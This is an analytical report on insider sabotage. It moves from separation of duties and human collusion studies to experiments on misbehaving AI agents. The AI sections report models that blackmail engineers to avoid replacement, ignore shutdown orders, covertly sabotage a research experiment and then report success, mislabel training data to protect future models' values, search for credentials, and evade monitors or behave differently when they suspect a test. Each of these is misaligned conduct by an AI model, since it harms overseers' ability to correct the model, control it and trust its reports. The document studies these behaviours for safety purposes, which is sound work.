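In real companies, assigning people to a task without breaking the rules is usually easier than this suggests, because tasks have few steps. Suppose a task has ten steps and the rules say only that certain steps must go to different people. Any step with at least ten permitted people can be filled last, because the other nine steps can use at most nine of them. A computer then has to search only the steps with nine or fewer candidates, which leaves at most 9¹⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion, however many people the company employs. Wang and Li showed that, for rules of this kind, the difficulty rises steeply with the number of steps but only modestly with the number of staff. The problem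 can become harder if the rules concern relationships, such as a ban on approving a relative's work, or if the company also wants to know whether the task could be finished with some employees absent.

Under static separation, a company that wants every payment to need at least three people has to check whether any two employees together hold all the necessary permissions. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri proved that the general version of this check, for groups of any size, is also intractable in the worst case. Bans on holding particular pairs of roles are easy to enforce, but it can be hard to tell whether a set of bans achieves the company's aim. For instance, the three clerks' rules still let two people complete a purchase.

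### What fraud examiners found

A company can satisfy all these rules on paper and still lose money to staff who ignore them or collude. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members about people who defraud their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

The examiners named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in 33% of cases, and the override of controls in another 19%. "Internal controls" covers much more than separation of duties, so these figures don't show how often that rule was missing. Overrides were about as common in frauds by ordinary employees as in frauds by owners and executives (20% each), so overriding a control evidently doesn't require high rank.

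Frauds with more culprits cost much more:

| Culprits | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

ACFE suggests that accomplices can get past controls more easily. That is plausible, but a large scheme may also need more people, and a large loss may justify a longer investigation that finds more accomplices. The median loss was higher when the accomplices were customers ($372,000) or vendors ($240,000) than when they were other employees ($200,000). Dividing work among staff does little to stop a supplier who sends false invoices and shares the proceeds with an insider.

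Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, compared with 15% for internal audit and 13% for management review. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips uncovered about a quarter of all the frauds. Automated transaction monitoring uncovered at most 3%. These figures support having more people see the work, but they don't show how many tips came from someone whose approval the fraudster needed.

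Organisations that rotated jobs or made staff take holidays, so that somebody else did their work, had a median loss of $65,000, against $128,000 for the others. But ACFE found lower losses with all 18 controls it compared. Losses were half as large even in organisations with a code of conduct, and a document alone is unlikely to have caused that difference. Organisations with one control probably have several others and may be better run. Separation of duties is not among the 18, so the survey does not directly measure its effect.

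The way ACFE collected the cases also affects the results. Each examiner described the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and had to be reasonably sure who did it. Frauds with several culprits tend to be larger, so asking for the largest probably inflates their share of the cases, although undiscovered conspiracies would have the opposite effect. The survey can describe how known frauds got through, but not how many a second-signature rule prevented, because it has no cases from organisations where the rule deterred an employee from trying.

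### Pairs who lie together

In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) tested whether working with a partner makes people more or less honest. Pairs of people in Germany rolled dice in private, so nobody could check their reports. The first player reported a number to the second, who then rolled and reported too. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number in euros. Otherwise, neither earned anything. Each pair played 20 rounds.

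Honest players would match one time in six, but the 20 pairs reported matches 81.5% of the time. The researchers also tested people who played both parts alone, and pairs in which the second player received €1 a round whatever happened.

| Players | Reported matches | Estimated share of non-matches turned into matches |
|---|---|---|
| Honest players (expected) | 16.7% | 0% |
| Pairs, second player on fixed pay | 41.5% | 30% |
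| One person playing both parts | 55% | 46% |
| Pairs who both profited from a match | 81.5% | 78% |

The last column assumes that players reported every true match. A partner who shared the profit made lying more common than it was among people working alone, whereas lying was less common with a partner on fixed pay. Even on fixed pay, many second players apparently lied just to benefit the other person.

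Lying also spread within pairs. In the five pairs whose first player reported a six in every round, the second player reported a match in every round. Only 5 of the other 15 second players did so.

The basic result has held up fairly well. Weisel and Shalvi repeated it in Britain. In *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty*, Du, Ma and colleagues (2021) used pairs who sat face to face. Wouda and colleagues also replicated it, though with a smaller effect, according to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*.

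The game is a poor model of an approver, though. The second player could not see the first player's die, so they had nothing to check, and they earned money only by agreeing. Their situation is closer to that of two salespeople who share a bonus based on figures they report themselves.

*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined results from 123 experimental treatments involving 10,923 participants. People lied more when their partners lied and as a task went on, and less when their lies hurt a third party. They also lied more when the stakes were higher, although doubling the payments had made no difference in Weisel and Shalvi's British experiment.

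The analysis includes some tasks in which one person could check another's work, such as marking a partner's quiz. But 78% of the decisions came from the paired dice game and its variants, and Leib and colleagues included only tasks in which nobody punished dishonesty. Their results therefore apply better to partners who are safe from discovery than to a clerk who could lose her job.

### Two officials and a bribe

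The four-eyes principle requires at least two people to take part in a decision. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it in a bribery game at the University of Munich. A briber could offer an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then do the briber a favour, which earned the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost "the public" 24. The public was either other participants or the charity Doctors Without Borders. The official could also keep the bribe and do nothing in return, which cost the public only 4.

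In some versions, two officials decided together. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and tried again, then chatted by computer for a minute. If they still disagreed, the choice less favourable to the briber applied, so either official could block the deal.

Schikora found more corruption with two officials than with one, despite this veto and even when each received as much as a lone official would have. The veto should make two officials harder to corrupt. If each would accept a deal 60% of the time and they decided independently, both would accept only 36% of the time. Their messages suggest that corruption increased because they discussed mostly profit, which crowded out concern for others.

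The result needs careful interpretation because the experiment counted only completed deals as corruption. An official who took the money and did nothing counted as less corrupt, despite being dishonest. Keeping the money without doing the favour earned the most in any single round, but the same players met for ten rounds, and a cheated briber had little reason to pay again. Pairs seem to have been better at seeing that keeping the bargain would earn more over time. The game also had no risk of discovery, only a fixed cost for doing the favour, so neither official had to worry that the other would report the bribe.

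Other bribery experiments had different results. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side, which made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, counts two experiments in which the principle increased corruption and one in which it reduced it. Three small experiments with different rules are too few to show which result is typical.

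A second person with a different job had a clearer effect. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports a bribery experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when a "Monitor" who might report it was present, because participants expected to be exposed.

### When a second person restrains and when a second person corrupts

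The monitor and Schikora's second official were both additional people who could have stopped a bribe. The monitor's role was to expose a deal, but the second official profited from one and discussed it with a partner before deciding.

The value of a second signature depends heavily on this independence. As an invented example, suppose 5% of clerks would take part in a fraud if it were easy. If the first clerk cannot influence the second, both are willing in only 0.25% of pairs. If a dishonest clerk can win over half of the colleagues he approaches, the figure rises to about 2.5%, ten times as high, even though the company still requires two signatures.

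Pressure can compromise a second person, as greed can. The administrator in Keeney and colleagues' report got the only backup tapes by bullying the coworker who held them. A junior employee who has to approve her manager's expenses is in a similar position, even if she gains nothing from them.

To keep the second person independent, a company can pay approvers the same whether or not a deal goes through and have them report to a different manager. It can also vary who works with whom, as Clark and Wilson proposed. The dice games support this, since partners grew less honest over repeated rounds. An approver also needs separate evidence, such as a delivery note sent straight from the warehouse. Otherwise she can confirm only that her colleague's form is complete.

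Organisations can also give conspirators a reason to distrust each other. Leib suggested in *Scientific American* that organisations forgive whistleblowers for their own part in wrongdoing if they come forward. Each conspirator would then have to worry that the other will confess first, which the dice players did not.

### Delay, staffing and overrides

Each additional person adds a delay, and the company needs enough staff to cover absences. This is hardest for small organisations. In ACFE's survey, only 8% of victim organisations with fewer than 100 employees rotated jobs or required holidays, compared with 32% of larger ones, and 41% had management review, compared with 79%. Their median loss of $126,000 was slightly higher than in any larger size group, and it is a much bigger share of a small firm's income. Lambsdorff's *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* discusses criticism that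 anti-corruption measures can be expensive, useless or even harmful, and uses the four-eyes principle as one of six examples.

Delays put pressure on people to make exceptions. If Carla is ill and a supplier threatens to stop deliveries, the manager may let Ben approve the invoice or log in as Carla. Either would be reasonable for a day, but Ben may still have that access a year later. In the sabotage cases, forgotten access of this kind gave some insiders a way back in. A safer override would expire automatically and leave a record for someone not involved in the purchase to review. ACFE's 19% figure does not separate overrides that began as emergencies from those that were dishonest from the start, and a company without such records could not easily tell them apart either.

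Approvers can also sign without reading. If a company receives 10,000 invoices a year and each takes ten minutes to check properly, checking them all takes about 1,670 hours, close to a full-time job. At $30 an hour, that costs about $50,000, a little less than the median loss from a fraud with one culprit. Under these assumptions, careful checking pays for itself if it prevents about one such fraud a year.

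But approvers can fall into the trust trap too, and may start to skim after thousands of clean invoices. Skimming is hard to detect because a careless signature looks the same as a careful one. The first clerk may also take less care, knowing that somebody else will check. A company that cannot spend ten minutes on every invoice might do better to thoroughly examine the large ones and a random sample of the rest than to collect a second signature on all of them.

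Separation of duties works by requiring two people to decide independently before a fraud can happen, and it fails when shared profit, pressure or habit leads the second person to follow the first.

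## Warning signs in single AI agents: experiments on motive, stated reasoning and test conditions

Most saboteurs in the case files attacked after an event such as losing a job or quarrelling with an employer. Agentic Misalignment, a study Anthropic published in June 2025, put AI agents in a comparable position. The agents either faced the threat of replacement or had been given a goal that conflicted with their company's.

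### The blackmail experiment

In the best-known scenario, a model working inside a fictional company could read the company's email. It learned that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the model's only real options were to accept replacement or to blackmail the engineer.

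Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, the model could cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die. Most were willing to do so when they faced both replacement and conflicting goals.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas real work usually offers other options. Because the scenario was built to produce blackmail, the 96% rate is almost no guide to how often agents blackmail people in real work.

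The models' motive is also less clear than it looks. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the behaviour mainly to a gap in safety training, which at the time was almost entirely chat and seldom covered agents using tools. The researchers think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in such stories tend to. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Further training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

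The original scenes have since lost much of their value as tests. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), 48 runs of the blackmail scene and a corporate-espionage scene on four models produced only refusals, some of them cut off by a length limit. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after training on similar scenes, but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A company can therefore train away the behavior that a test measures while much of the misbehavior remains in other situations.

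### Running the same agent with and without the trigger

The case files lacked a comparison group of employees who went through similar events and did no harm. Researchers can create a comparison group for an AI agent by running it many times from the same starting point, with and without the trigger, and comparing how often harm follows.

In Google DeepMind's *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Gemini models had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing them. When the scenario included a sentence about wiping the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), 6.2% of runs ended in sabotage, compared with 0.2% without that sentence.

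*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gives a formula for such comparisons, although it concerns hints in test questions and not threats:

share due to the trigger = (rate with trigger − rate without trigger) / rate with trigger

For the Gemini scenario this is (6.2 − 0.2) / 6.2, or about 97%. The formula gives a minimum for the share of sabotage that the threat caused, though nobody can tell which individual acts would have happened anyway.

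A threat that causes nearly all the sabotage in one scenario can still be a poor warning sign. A monitor that flagged every run containing the threat would have a precision of 6.2%, because the other 94% of those runs involved no sabotage. Suppose that 1 in 100 of a company's jobs contained a similar threat, and that the sabotage rates stayed at 6.2% with a threat and 0.2% without one. In 100,000 jobs, there would be 62 acts of sabotage in the 1,000 jobs with a threat and 198 in the other 99,000. The monitor would catch 62 of the 260 acts, or about a quarter.

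The company would do better to remove the threat, which is easier than removing every workplace grievance. But seemingly harmless wording can also matter, since removing the phrases "a powerful agentic AI" and "sandboxed environment" reduced sabotage further. One of the researchers told a commenter that such sensitivity is itself a form of misalignment, because nobody will manage to avoid every trigger phrase.

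Reruns also show that a single clean test proves little. In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a single run would have had a 79% chance of showing no unsanctioned actions, and ten independent runs would still have had about a 10% chance of showing none.

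### Goals and consequences as triggers

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) separately tested several possible triggers of scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with the assigned task. The tests used 400 scenarios and five older models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Pressure alone, such as a warning that failure would lead to replacement, raised the rate of scheming by 2 to 8 percentage points. An explicit long-term goal raised it much more, from between 22% and 32% to 76% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 79% in Qwen3-32B.

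One of these goals, given to an AI security auditor, was to establish lasting access and make itself hard to remove. An agent with that goal is more like an infiltrator sent into a company by a hostile employer than an employee with a grievance.

The absolute rates are not very reliable. When compared with human judgement on 250 runs, the monitoring model caught every case of scheming, but its accuracy and precision were both 83.03%, which is possible only if it also flagged every harmless run. Ruan and colleagues had also kept only scenarios in which at least one model appeared to scheme. The increase caused by giving a model a goal is more credible because the same monitor judged both conditions, although it may find signs of a long-term goal more easily when the prompt contains one.

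A trigger need not threaten the agent. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) followed up the 2025 study with *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, in which they asked models to label transcripts where another AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". The standard prompt added that this label would be used to train future models not to behave that way.

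Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of the calls. When the prompt said instead that the "compliant" label would discourage the behaviour, the figure fell to 3.3%, although the transcripts and the correct answers were the same. For Claude Mythos Preview, the same change reduced the figure from 85.6% to 16.7%, while deleting the sentence about consequences reduced it to 27.8%. By the formula, that sentence accounted for at least 68% of Claude Mythos Preview's wrong labels.

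Other companies' models were much less affected. GPT-5.5, for instance, gave the wrong label in 11.1% of calls under the standard prompt. But the comparison between companies is unfair, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about matters to which Claude models often object morally. The experiment does show that an agent can quietly corrupt a routine task for a reason that someone looking for threats or resentment would miss.

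These triggers depend heavily on the setting. In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) found misbehaviour in 2–3% of runs across 17 scenarios designed to tempt Gemini models into sabotage. The rate usually fell close to zero when the researchers made the scenarios more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave.

### Intent in the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. The nearest equivalent for a human insider is telling a coworker about the plan, and other people knew something about the plan in only 31% of the sabotage cases. An agent's reasoning is easier to collect and can be very explicit.

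In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected on ethical grounds to an experiment in a fictional research project it was working on, but its manager overruled it. Gemini wrote that cancelling the job would alert the team and that "the key, then, is to intervene subtly." It replaced a file so that the experiment would run normally but do nothing, and reported success. It admitted the change only when the manager asked directly whether the summary had left anything out.

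Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. The researchers found only one covert act in 220 runs of the other 11 models, but open interference was common. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped or altered the work without permission in 11 of its 20 runs but told the team. Twenty runs per model are too few for a firm ranking, since a model that sabotaged 10% of the time would still have about a 12% chance of showing no sabotage in 20 runs.

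Frank statements like Gemini's are useful only if they come before most harmful acts and seldom appear otherwise. Ruan and colleagues found exceptions in both directions. When they gave agents detailed hints on how to scheme, the share of runs with scheming in the reasoning but not in the actions ranged from 0.3% to 19.6%, depending on the model. The gap between reasoning and action was widest when agents were under pressure but had no long-term goal. In every condition, some agents also acted covertly without writing anything suspicious. These figures come from the same unreliable monitor.

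In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested on a larger scale how often an agent explains itself. They inserted orders to stop work into recorded sessions from two coding benchmarks and from real developers, and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. Each agent could check whether the order carried a valid signature from its operator.

| | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | Real developer sessions |
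|---|---|---|---|
| Agent did not stop | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| *Of these:* gave no reason | 52% | 24% | 9% |
| *Of these:* put the task first | 12% | 22% | 26% |
| *Of these:* found the order suspicious | 8% | 39% | 21% |

On SWE-bench Verified, a monitor that looked for a stated reason would have missed half the cases in which an agent failed to stop when ordered. An agent that keeps working is not always defying the order. Moonshot's Kimi K3 took one order to stop, which mentioned a nearly exhausted budget, as a reason to work faster. Biyani and colleagues classified reasons only when the agent failed to stop, so they did not measure how often an agent writes that its task comes first but stops anyway.

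### Whether the stated reason drives the act

A model may also write a reason that has little to do with what it does. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches*, using the blackmail scene and four models. For each model, they took 20 runs that ended in blackmail, removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time, and had the model continue from that point 100 times. If the removed sentence's idea came back later, they removed it again, until they had runs without it.

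They then compared the outcomes with and without the idea, using a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities of outcome a without and with the idea, and the sum is over all outcomes. D is zero if removing the idea changes nothing. Statements about self-preservation, such as a declaration that the model's survival comes first, had a D of only about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail and no blackmail were the only outcomes, a fall in blackmail from 60% to 57% would give a D of about 0.002.

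Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. This suggests that a monitor should pay more attention to what an agent proposes to do than to what it says about its survival. But Macar and colleagues started only from runs that ended in blackmail, so their results don't show how often similar plans appear in runs that don't end that way.

A model's stated reasoning can also omit what influenced its answer. In a separate experiment on multiple-choice questions, the researchers told a model that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which this hint made the wrong answer more likely, and for each question they picked a chain of thought that never mentioned the professor. When they copied parts of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint, the model was still more likely to give the wrong answer. The bias usually built up over many sentences, so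 a monitor might have found no single sentence to flag.

Anthropic had a more serious example in 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a misconfigured security test while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. The company at first accepted those statements as an explanation for the model's behavior. It later reran the model from points in the transcript, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A monitoring model that read the original reasoning accepted the claim of a simulation and missed the attack.

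### Preparations for harm

Many saboteurs in the case files had secretly created a way into the system beforehand. An AI agent might similarly collect passwords or permissions that its task does not require. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials. In Lynch and colleagues' experiment, Kimi K2.6 once made an unauthorised backup of a model without telling anyone.

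None of the experiments above measured how often an agent sought unnecessary access before causing harm, or how often it did so in runs that ended harmlessly. Both rates matter because much of an agent's preparation looks like ordinary work. Before Gemini sabotaged the fictional research project, it read the code and noticed, as a careful engineer would have, that the program would load a local file without checking it. Its first clearly improper step was planting the false file, and by then the sabotage had begun.

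Google DeepMind's researchers try to get around this with honeypots, which are opportunities for misconduct that an honest agent would have no reason to take. In one, a model reviews changes to software that monitors for scheming, including an upgrade to the monitoring model. A hostile agent might find an excuse to reverse the upgrade. The researchers argue that taking such an opportunity without prompting is strong evidence of misalignment. Honeypots therefore produce few false alarms, but an agent that doesn't take the opportunity may be honest, cautious or uninterested in that particular one.

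### An agent with no history

Changes in an employee's behaviour can warn colleagues only if they have time to notice them. Biyani and colleagues' experiments show how quickly outside text can redirect an agent. In runs without signatures, the researchers hid an order to stop, a mild form of prompt injection, in files and database results that the agents read as part of their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 orders and Grok 4.6 obeyed 15, while Claude Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed none.

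Such an agent may show no earlier sign, like the researcher in the web shop. But the agents least likely to obey planted orders were not safer in every respect. On the same benchmark, also without signatures, Qwen ignored 47.5% of ordinary orders to stop and Fable 5 ignored 23%.

### When the agent suspects a test

A problem with all these experiments is that the agent may realise it is being tested. The researchers behind the 2025 study asked Claude whether the blackmail scene was real. Claude blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the scene was real and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test, according to one of the researchers, quoted in thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*.

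That is a large difference, but the researchers did not assign the belief at random. A model already inclined to refuse might also have been more likely to call the scene a test. Later results are mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the research project in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test and 4 of the 8 where it did not. Google DeepMind's researchers found that suspecting a test usually made Gemini behave more safely, but sometimes led it to misbehave because it thought it was supposed to demonstrate deception.

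Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models in simulated AI safety research and found no sabotage, with or without a threat of replacement. An automated grader flagged some runs, but every flagged run that people reviewed was a false alarm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

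A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Souly and colleagues showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which came from a test. On ordinary coding tasks the models did little better than guessing, with the best right 62% of the time, but they did better on the sabotage scenarios. Models may recognise these tests by the opportunity for sabotage itself, and making the simulated office more realistic would not remove that clue.

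This makes improvement hard to interpret. In Anthropic's simulated version of the security incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise the test.

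Telling agents that someone is watching them is not a reliable remedy. In Ruan and colleagues' experiments, warning agents that monitors could see their actions but not their reasoning raised the measured rate of scheming by about five percentage points in three models, though this evidence is suggestive at most. Building tests from real work looks more promising, since judges found Biyani and colleagues' tests much harder to recognise as tests when they came from real developers' sessions.

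Testing can still catch some malicious agents before a company deploys them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated auditor examine five models. The pair identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

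## Experiments with a bad agent placed in an AI team: how much harm trust does

Researchers place a faulty or hostile agent in a working team and measure the harm to the team, because auditing a single agent cannot show how teammates would respond to its messages.

In the web shop, the compromised researcher could do harm in four ways. The coder might believe a false claim in the researcher's report, such as that a library is safe. The coder might also obey an instruction relayed in the report, or copy bad conduct, such as skipping a test because it saw the researcher skip one. Finally, the report might stay in the team's shared files and mislead other agents after the company has removed the researcher.

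*SoK*, the review of research on agent-team security, warns that a failure inside a team may have nothing to do with teamwork. Checking this usually requires comparing the team with a lone agent, which only some of these experiments do.

### False claims and the shape of the team

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested six existing team designs with one faulty agent in each. The teams had two to five agents running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They wrote short programs, solved trick arithmetic problems, translated sentences and judged chatbot answers. In some runs the researchers rewrote the faulty agent's instructions so that it hid mistakes in its work. In others they intercepted its messages and corrupted a fifth of the lines or sentences.

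Performance fell by 23.7% in chains, where each agent hands its work to the next, and by 10.5% in flat teams, where all the agents talk to one another. It fell by only 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where one agent sits above others who confer. The paper's conclusion instead gives 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams, one figure for each way of introducing errors, without explaining why these differ from 5.5%. Performance fell most in programming (22.6%) and least in translation (4.7%).

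This experiment did compare teams with a single agent. Teams with no faulty member scored about five points higher than the single agent, but a faulty member could erase that advantage or push the team's score below the single agent's.

Huang and colleagues think hierarchical teams did well because the agent at the top saw several answers to the same problem. If so, a manager that received only one worker's output would not have this protection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) supports this explanation. It introduced faults into agents' messages and found that hierarchical teams did as badly as chains, with both completing about 3% of tasks, while flat teams completed 53%. The flat teams had an extra direct channel that still carried the information later agents needed.

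The extra channel mostly prevented failures that something would have flagged. In a matched subset of runs with complete detection data, flat teams failed 32% of the time, and about half of those failures were silent, meaning that nothing flagged them. The other teams failed about 95% of the time, but fewer than a fifth of their failures were silent. Silent failures therefore made up about 17% of runs in that subset for every design.

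In two of Huang and colleagues' teams, a faulty agent did more damage when it assigned the work than when it carried it out. Agents also trusted written assurances too readily. The other agents noticed an error in a line of code when it had no comment, but accepted the line when it came with a comment that the bug had been fixed.

### One liar among six agents

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NetSafe*, had six GPT-4o-mini agents answer the same questions and then discuss them for ten rounds. One agent argued for wrong answers. The researchers varied which agents could read each other's messages and measured the accuracy of the other five agents before and after the discussion.

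| Shape of the network | Facts | Common sense | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5% → 84.2% | 64.9% → 65.4% | 86.6% → 83.7% |
| Cycle | 93.9% → 78.2% | 63.9% → 61.4% | 87.1% → 83.9% |
| Tree | 93.9% → 75.0% | 63.2% → 57.5% | 87.6% → 83.0% |
| Star | 95.0% → 66.8% | 64.1% → 53.5% | 86.7% → 84.8% |
| Complete (everyone hears everyone) | 94.1% → 80.4% | 63.6% → 58.3% | 87.1% → 85.8% |

The agents gave their first answers before hearing from anyone, so the left-hand figures are for agents working alone. The declines therefore happened during the discussion, but we would need a matching team without a liar to see what effect ten rounds of discussion have on their own.

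Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected networks are more vulnerable. Their figures only partly support this, because the complete network beat the star on all three sets of questions and did better than any other network on maths. In a complete network, every agent hears the lying agent directly, but it also hears four honest ones. The losses on maths were small in every network, perhaps because an agent can redo a calculation but can't look up a fact.

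The chain was the worst design in Huang and colleagues' experiment but usually the best in *NetSafe*. Huang and colleagues' chains passed the work itself through the faulty agent. In *NetSafe* every agent answered for itself, so a chain only kept most of them away from the lying agent. Yu (2024) noted in the first version of *NetSafe* that networks were safer when their agents were farther from it on average. To choose a safe network shape, a company needs to know whether its agents split up a task or each do the same one.

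The agents were much better at resisting prejudice and openly harmful content than at resisting plain false statements. A false claim about a currency library would look like one of these false statements.

In such experiments, some of the measured attack success can predate the discussion. In *G-Safeguard* (2025), an attacker tried to persuade a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents to give wrong answers to common-sense questions. The attack success rate rose from 29% at the outset to 46% after three rounds, so discussion probably accounted for only the 17-point increase.

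These experiments are too old to be a guide to current error rates, since they used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which all date from 2024 or earlier. The newer experiments below don't repeat them exactly, but they show that current models can still follow a bad teammate.

### When the models hardly talk

In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) added one malicious model to a group of five specialised versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. They tested the groups on ten sets of questions covering safety, reasoning, knowledge, coding and following instructions.

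The worst losses occurred when a program called a router picked one model to answer each question. Average performance fell by up to 35% with one router and 22% with another. The worst falls were 5% when the models debated and 7% when they gave each other feedback. Misplaced trust between agents can't explain the routers' losses, because the chosen model answered alone and no other model saw its answer.

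The harm also depended on how the researchers made the model malicious. With routers, a model instructed to misbehave lowered performance by about 3% on average, while one trained with reversed rewards lowered it by 12%. Experiments that create a bad agent by instruction, as most of those in this section do, may therefore underestimate the harm from an agent made malicious by training.

*Among Us* compares each group with the same group before the malicious model joined, not with a single model. Adding the malicious model also increased the group from five members to six. The extra member may be why one debating group scored 73% on school maths with the malicious model and 65% without it.

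### Remedies for false claims

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. The "Challenger" adds instructions that let every agent dispute the messages it receives, and the "Inspector" is an extra agent that reads and corrects all messages. In a three-agent programming chain, a faulty coder cut the share of correct programs from 76.2% to 43.3%. The Challenger raised the share to 70.7%, the Inspector to 74.4%, and both together to 75.0%, which recovered 96% of the loss.

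Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got much poorer results from the same remedies in *PropGuard*. In a chain of agents answering common-sense questions, the attack success rate was 52% without a defence, 44% with the Challenger and 51% with the Inspector. On maths problems, both remedies raised the rate from 25% to about 40%. Yan and colleagues were testing the remedies as rivals to their own defence, so they had little reason to tune them. But the difference may also be real, because other agents can test a faulty program, while challenging an argument may just give the attacker another chance to argue.

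In *Among Us*, an outside supervisor model scored each member's first answer and removed the lowest scorers. On one set of safety questions, a malicious model had reduced a router's score from 57% to 37%, and the supervisor brought it back to 54%. Letting the members vote out suspicious colleagues worked slightly less well. Across the tests, the remedies recovered about 95% of the original performance on average. But the supervisor probably removed some weak honest models too, since one group scored 64% on general knowledge with the supervisor, compared with 54% before any malicious model joined.

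### Telling an agent whom to trust

In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) varied how much one agent trusted another by telling it, for example, that it trusted the other "not at all" or "very much". The first agent held confidential information, such as a warehouse code or staff salaries, and the second asked for help with a task. Across 1,488 conversations in 19 scenarios, the researchers counted how often the first agent gave away more than the task required.

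| Model | Leaks at low trust | At default trust | At high trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

These figures come from one software framework for running agents. In another, DeepSeek leaked in 38% of conversations even at low trust, so the framework can matter as much as the stated level of trust.

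The experiment shows that agents act on a statement about trust, but it doesn't show that they come to trust a colleague who has proved reliable, as managers do in the trust trap. It also counts some reasonable conduct as a leak. In one scenario, the warehouse is on fire and an employee needs the code to save the gold. Many people would give the code to an employee they trusted.

Xu and colleagues say that trust also helped agents complete their tasks, which would make trust a trade-off. But the three success rates they quote for Llama-3-8B are identical to its leak rates, so they are not separate evidence that trust helped.

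One remedy split each secret among several agents, so that no single agent could reveal all of it. At high trust, this cut leaks from 50% to 39% for DeepSeek and from 71% to 38% for Llama-3-8B. Xu and colleagues also report that it made DeepSeek's leak rate 80% less sensitive to trust, as measured by the variance across the three trust levels. Part of that drop in variance came from an increase in leaks at low trust, from 12% to 21%. DeepSeek's average leak rate across the three levels fell only from 35% to 30%. The other remedy, a guardian agent that checked what the first agent was about to say, lowered DeepSeek's average to 28%. At low trust, the guardian reduced DeepSeek's leaks from 12% to 10% but raised Llama-3-8B's from 5% to 9%.

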